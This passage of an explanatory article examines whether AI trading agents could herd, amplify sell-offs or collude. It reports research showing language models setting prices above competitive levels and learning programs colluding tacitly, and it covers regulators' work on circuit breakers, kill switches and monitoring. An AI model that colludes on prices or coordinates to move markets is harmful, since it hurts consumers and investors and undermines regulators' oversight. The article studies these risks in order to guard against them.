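If the price is still 50, the third trader should ignore the bad hint and buy. The fourth should do the same, and soon everyone is buying without adding any information. But if the first two purchases have raised the price to about 84, the third trader should sell, because the share is worth only 70 to them. Whether it makes sense to copy others therefore depends on whether the price has adjusted to their trades.

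In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, gave language models versions of experiments like this. The models made more rational choices than people had, and relied mainly on their own information rather than the trend. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, as a fund is likely to tell them, they could be led to follow the crowd when that was the best strategy.

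Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) used a different experiment that often produces bubbles when people take part. Traders buy and sell an asset whose underlying value they know. When language models did the trading, the price stayed near that value, with only a mild tendency towards bubbles, whether the traders were all copies of one model or several models competed. The models' trading strategies also varied less than people's do. In the example above, the shared limit also produced steadier prices and less variety for nine days. The experiment is less informative about a real crisis, because nobody then knows what the asset is worth.

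Language models do amplify each other's swings in other settings. The beer-game agents did so even when they were told to be risk-neutral. Each agent reacted to orders from the agent below it in the supply chain, much as a trader reacts to prices that other traders have moved.

Agents might also keep prices high without agreeing to do so, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two dealers each earn $500 a day while both keep a wide margin between their buying and selling prices. If one cuts its margin, it earns $800 that day, but the other then cuts its margin too, and both earn $200 a day from then on. The dealer that cut first gains $300 once and loses $300 on every later day. Two agents that learn this may keep their margins wide without communicating.

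In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions substantially affected how far above it they went. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji also found collusion in simulated financial markets, among simpler programs that learn by trial and error. One way those programs came to collude was by learning the same mistaken lesson about which trades to avoid, so similarity alone could lead agents to collude even if they never work out a strategy.

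### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In March 2026 it saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). It asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

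Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England was waiting to see what would happen. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected that description in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. In June the Bank joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a simulation where language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers plan to compare the models with traders that follow fixed rules, find out what makes agents act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour.

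Breeden (2026) said in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond to the same triggers in similar ways, they could make markets more volatile in a crisis. Breeden suggested exploring whether markets need protections similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also raised the idea of including public policy aims in the agents' objectives, but presented both ideas as subjects for research and did not propose a rule.

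In a speech called *Principals and Agents* on 11 November, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the presence of enough willing buyers and sellers). Jakubowski (2026) reports the warning in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

The committee met eight days later and still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). It also concluded that firms' actions could together destabilise a market even if each firm intended its own, so controls inside firms might not be enough. It wants the authorities to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate as agents become faster and more autonomous, but the record doesn't specify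 any new ones.

The committee was also concerned about agents that act for consumers. If a million savers each let an agent move £5,000 to whichever bank pays the most interest, a small change in rates could move £5 billion in a day. Every agent would be doing what its owner wanted, and the bank that lost the deposits would have little time to respond.

### Pausing a market

Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced market-wide breakers after October 1987, when US shares fell by more than a fifth in one day. Part of the selling came from many funds that used "portfolio insurance" and so followed similar rules for selling as prices fell.

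In the example with 100 funds, a pause on the tenth day might give buyers time to raise cash, so that the price fell to 85 instead of 75. But all 100 funds would still want to sell when trading resumed, because the pause wouldn't change their limits. Traders who expect a pause may also sell sooner. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that investors had hurried to sell before it halted trading. Agents that know what triggers the breaker could do the same thing faster.

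A kill switch stops particular agents rather than all trading. That makes sense if one model is faulty, but it may also stop agents that would have bought, and firms may have nobody ready to take over. Slides for a talk by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier include the phrase "kill switch illusion" beside a proposal to test how much firms depend on the technology. In the accompanying paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), he calls for separate market segments that keep a human fallback. Trading could continue in such a segment while the agents were switched off, but only if enough people still traded there in normal times.

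Funds could avoid much of the problem by selling gradually, say a tenth of their holding each day, but each fund has a reason to sell quickly. When all 100 reach their limit at 90, the first to sell gets about 90 and the last about 85, even with the milder price effect. A fund that sells slowly while the others hurry therefore bears more of the loss. A careful firm can't solve the problem alone, which is the main argument for rules that apply to the whole market.

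### Reasons to expect less trouble

Hardly any firms let agents trade freely. In the UK survey, only about 2% had broadly autonomous agents of any kind. If only two of the 100 funds shared a limit, their joint sale would lower the price by 0.1. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. The traders have an interest in that forecast, but it is consistent with the survey.

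People also herd, and similar strategies and borrowed money can cause trouble without language models. The November record describes hedge funds with similar strategies selling French government bonds, which contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Some hedge funds also worsened a fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections by selling as prices fell. In South Korea, funds that borrow to magnify the daily movements of shares amplified falls when they adjusted their holdings. A fair test of agents would therefore measure whether they move together more than the traders they replace.

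Firms can also give their agents different instructions. If all 100 funds state their own loss limits, the market behaves as it did in the first version of the example, even if every agent runs on the same model. This works only if the limits differ. If a software supplier's template suggests 10% and many funds keep it, they could end up sharing a limit again. The model's default would also still govern any decision the instructions don't cover.

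Agents that calculate well might steady a market. If forced sales push a share's price down to 85, a risk-neutral agent with spare cash and good reason to value the share at 95 would buy it. If many agents did this, their buying would limit the fall. But if they all use the same model and it overvalues the share, they will all buy too early and run out of cash together. The outcome depends on how accurate their shared estimate is and how much borrowed money they use.

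### Data that would show agents moving together

Regulators first need to know which firms depend on the same suppliers. From 18 March 2027, UK firms will have to report their important outside suppliers in a common format, and the Financial Policy Committee expects these reports to reveal where many firms rely on the same one. Regulators can't tell from a supplier's name which version of a model a firm uses or what limits the firm has set, so they would have to collect that information separately. The committee has called for AI agents acting for consumers to leave a record of which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. If trading agents left the same record, regulators could distinguish their orders from people's.

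They could then measure how closely the orders move together. For *n* funds whose daily orders vary by similar amounts, the average correlation between them is

(variance of the total ÷ sum of the separate variances − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Suppose the net orders of each of 100 agent-run funds have a standard deviation of £1 million a day. If the funds traded independently, their total net orders would have a standard deviation of £10 million. If the total's standard deviation is instead £33 million, the average correlation between the funds' orders is (1,089 / 100 − 1) / 99, or about 0.10. For a similar group of 100 funds run by people, the total might have a standard deviation of £25 million, which gives a correlation of about 0.05. That correlation includes the effect of shared news, so the difference between the two groups is a better sign of what the agents add than the agent-run funds' correlation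 alone.

Regulators can use a model update to isolate the effect of the model. Suppose a developer releases a new version on a Monday, and the funds that use it cut their shareholdings by 6% that week while similar funds on other models cut theirs by 1%. The update would probably explain the difference of five percentage points, because both groups saw the same news. Regulators would need to know the exact date each fund changed version, and evidence from several updates would be more convincing than evidence from one.

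A regulator can still miss the danger if it looks only at trading records from ordinary weeks. The 100 funds with a shared limit of 10% sold nothing for nine days, so their orders wouldn't have revealed the limit. To find such a limit in advance, the regulator could ask every firm to run its agent through the same simulated market fall, using the agent's real instructions and reserves. Each firm would report the price at which its agent began to sell and how much it sold. If 70 of 100 agents began between 89 and 91, the regulator would know in advance that a fall to around 90 might set off mass selling.
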